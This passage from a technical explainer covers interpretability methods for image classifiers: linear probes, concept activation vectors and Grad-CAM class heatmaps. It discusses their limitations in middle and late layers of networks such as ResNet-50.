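If purity is near 0.5 but the probe is accurate and removing the direction makes the network often confuse cats and dogs, the layer already contains information about the two classes that the network uses. The clusters then overlap only because other differences between the images are larger. If the new classes are also easy to read from the layer, it encodes general features as well as classes.

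Probe accuracy near chance would fit the common reading better, especially if the layer transfers well. Even then, a probe with a hidden layer would be worth trying, in case the linear probe was too weak.

### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector represents a human concept, such as "striped", as a direction in one layer. Researchers collect images with stripes and random images without them, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. To test whether the concept matters for a class such as "zebra", they calculate how the class score z changes when the activations h move slightly in this direction:

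S = ∇z(h) · v

The usual score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of these images. It doesn't measure how large the increase would be.

A concept vector is the weight vector of a linear probe, so overlapping class clusters don't prevent us from finding one. Finding one doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The derivative S provides more information than a probe because it also depends on the later layers, but its meaning depends on what the vector represents.

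*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) shows that a concept vector often represents more than its label suggests. A vector for "striped" may also represent "red" if the network's activations for the two are related. In a middle layer where cats and dogs overlap, a vector for "dog" trained against random photographs could also represent fur or four legs. Including many cats among the negative examples would make this less likely.

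A vector can also depend on position. If all the stripes in the examples are on the left, the vector may represent stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. Flattened activations keep information about position, while average pooling removes most of it. Nicolson and colleagues also show that vectors from two layers generally can't have the same effect on the rest of the network, so a result from one middle layer may not hold for the next. They recommend testing several layers, checking related concepts and plotting how a vector depends on position.

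### Class heatmaps

A class heatmap marks the parts of an image that support a prediction. Grad-CAM, a popular method for making one, weights each channel by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all positions in that channel. It then sums the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero. Such methods commonly use the last convolutional layer, as *CausAdv* (2024) notes, but they also work on middle layers.

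The gradient passes through all the later layers, so a heatmap can be specific to a class even if no channel in the chosen layer is. A bright region in a heatmap for "violin" therefore doesn't mean the layer contains a violin detector. In layer 7 of ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues mapped two groups of channels closely associated with violins. In images from several classes, these groups highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands.

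Grad-CAM may also miss some of the evidence in earlier layers. Melander and colleagues found that channels in these layers often contribute strongly in favour of the predicted class at some positions and strongly against it at others. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which can't represent both effects.

Later layers have a different problem, because the influence of an object or background spreads beyond its original location. In ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, Wang and Lu replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from an image without the cue. This undid at most a fifth of the cue's effect on the class score from a median of 61% of the way through the network, or roughly the tenth of its sixteen blocks. A heatmap from a deeper layer could therefore highlight the wrong place, while one from an earlier layer may locate the evidence better but show parts that many classes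 share. A simple check is to cover the highlighted region in the image, much as Zeiler and Fergus did with a grey square, and see whether the class score falls.
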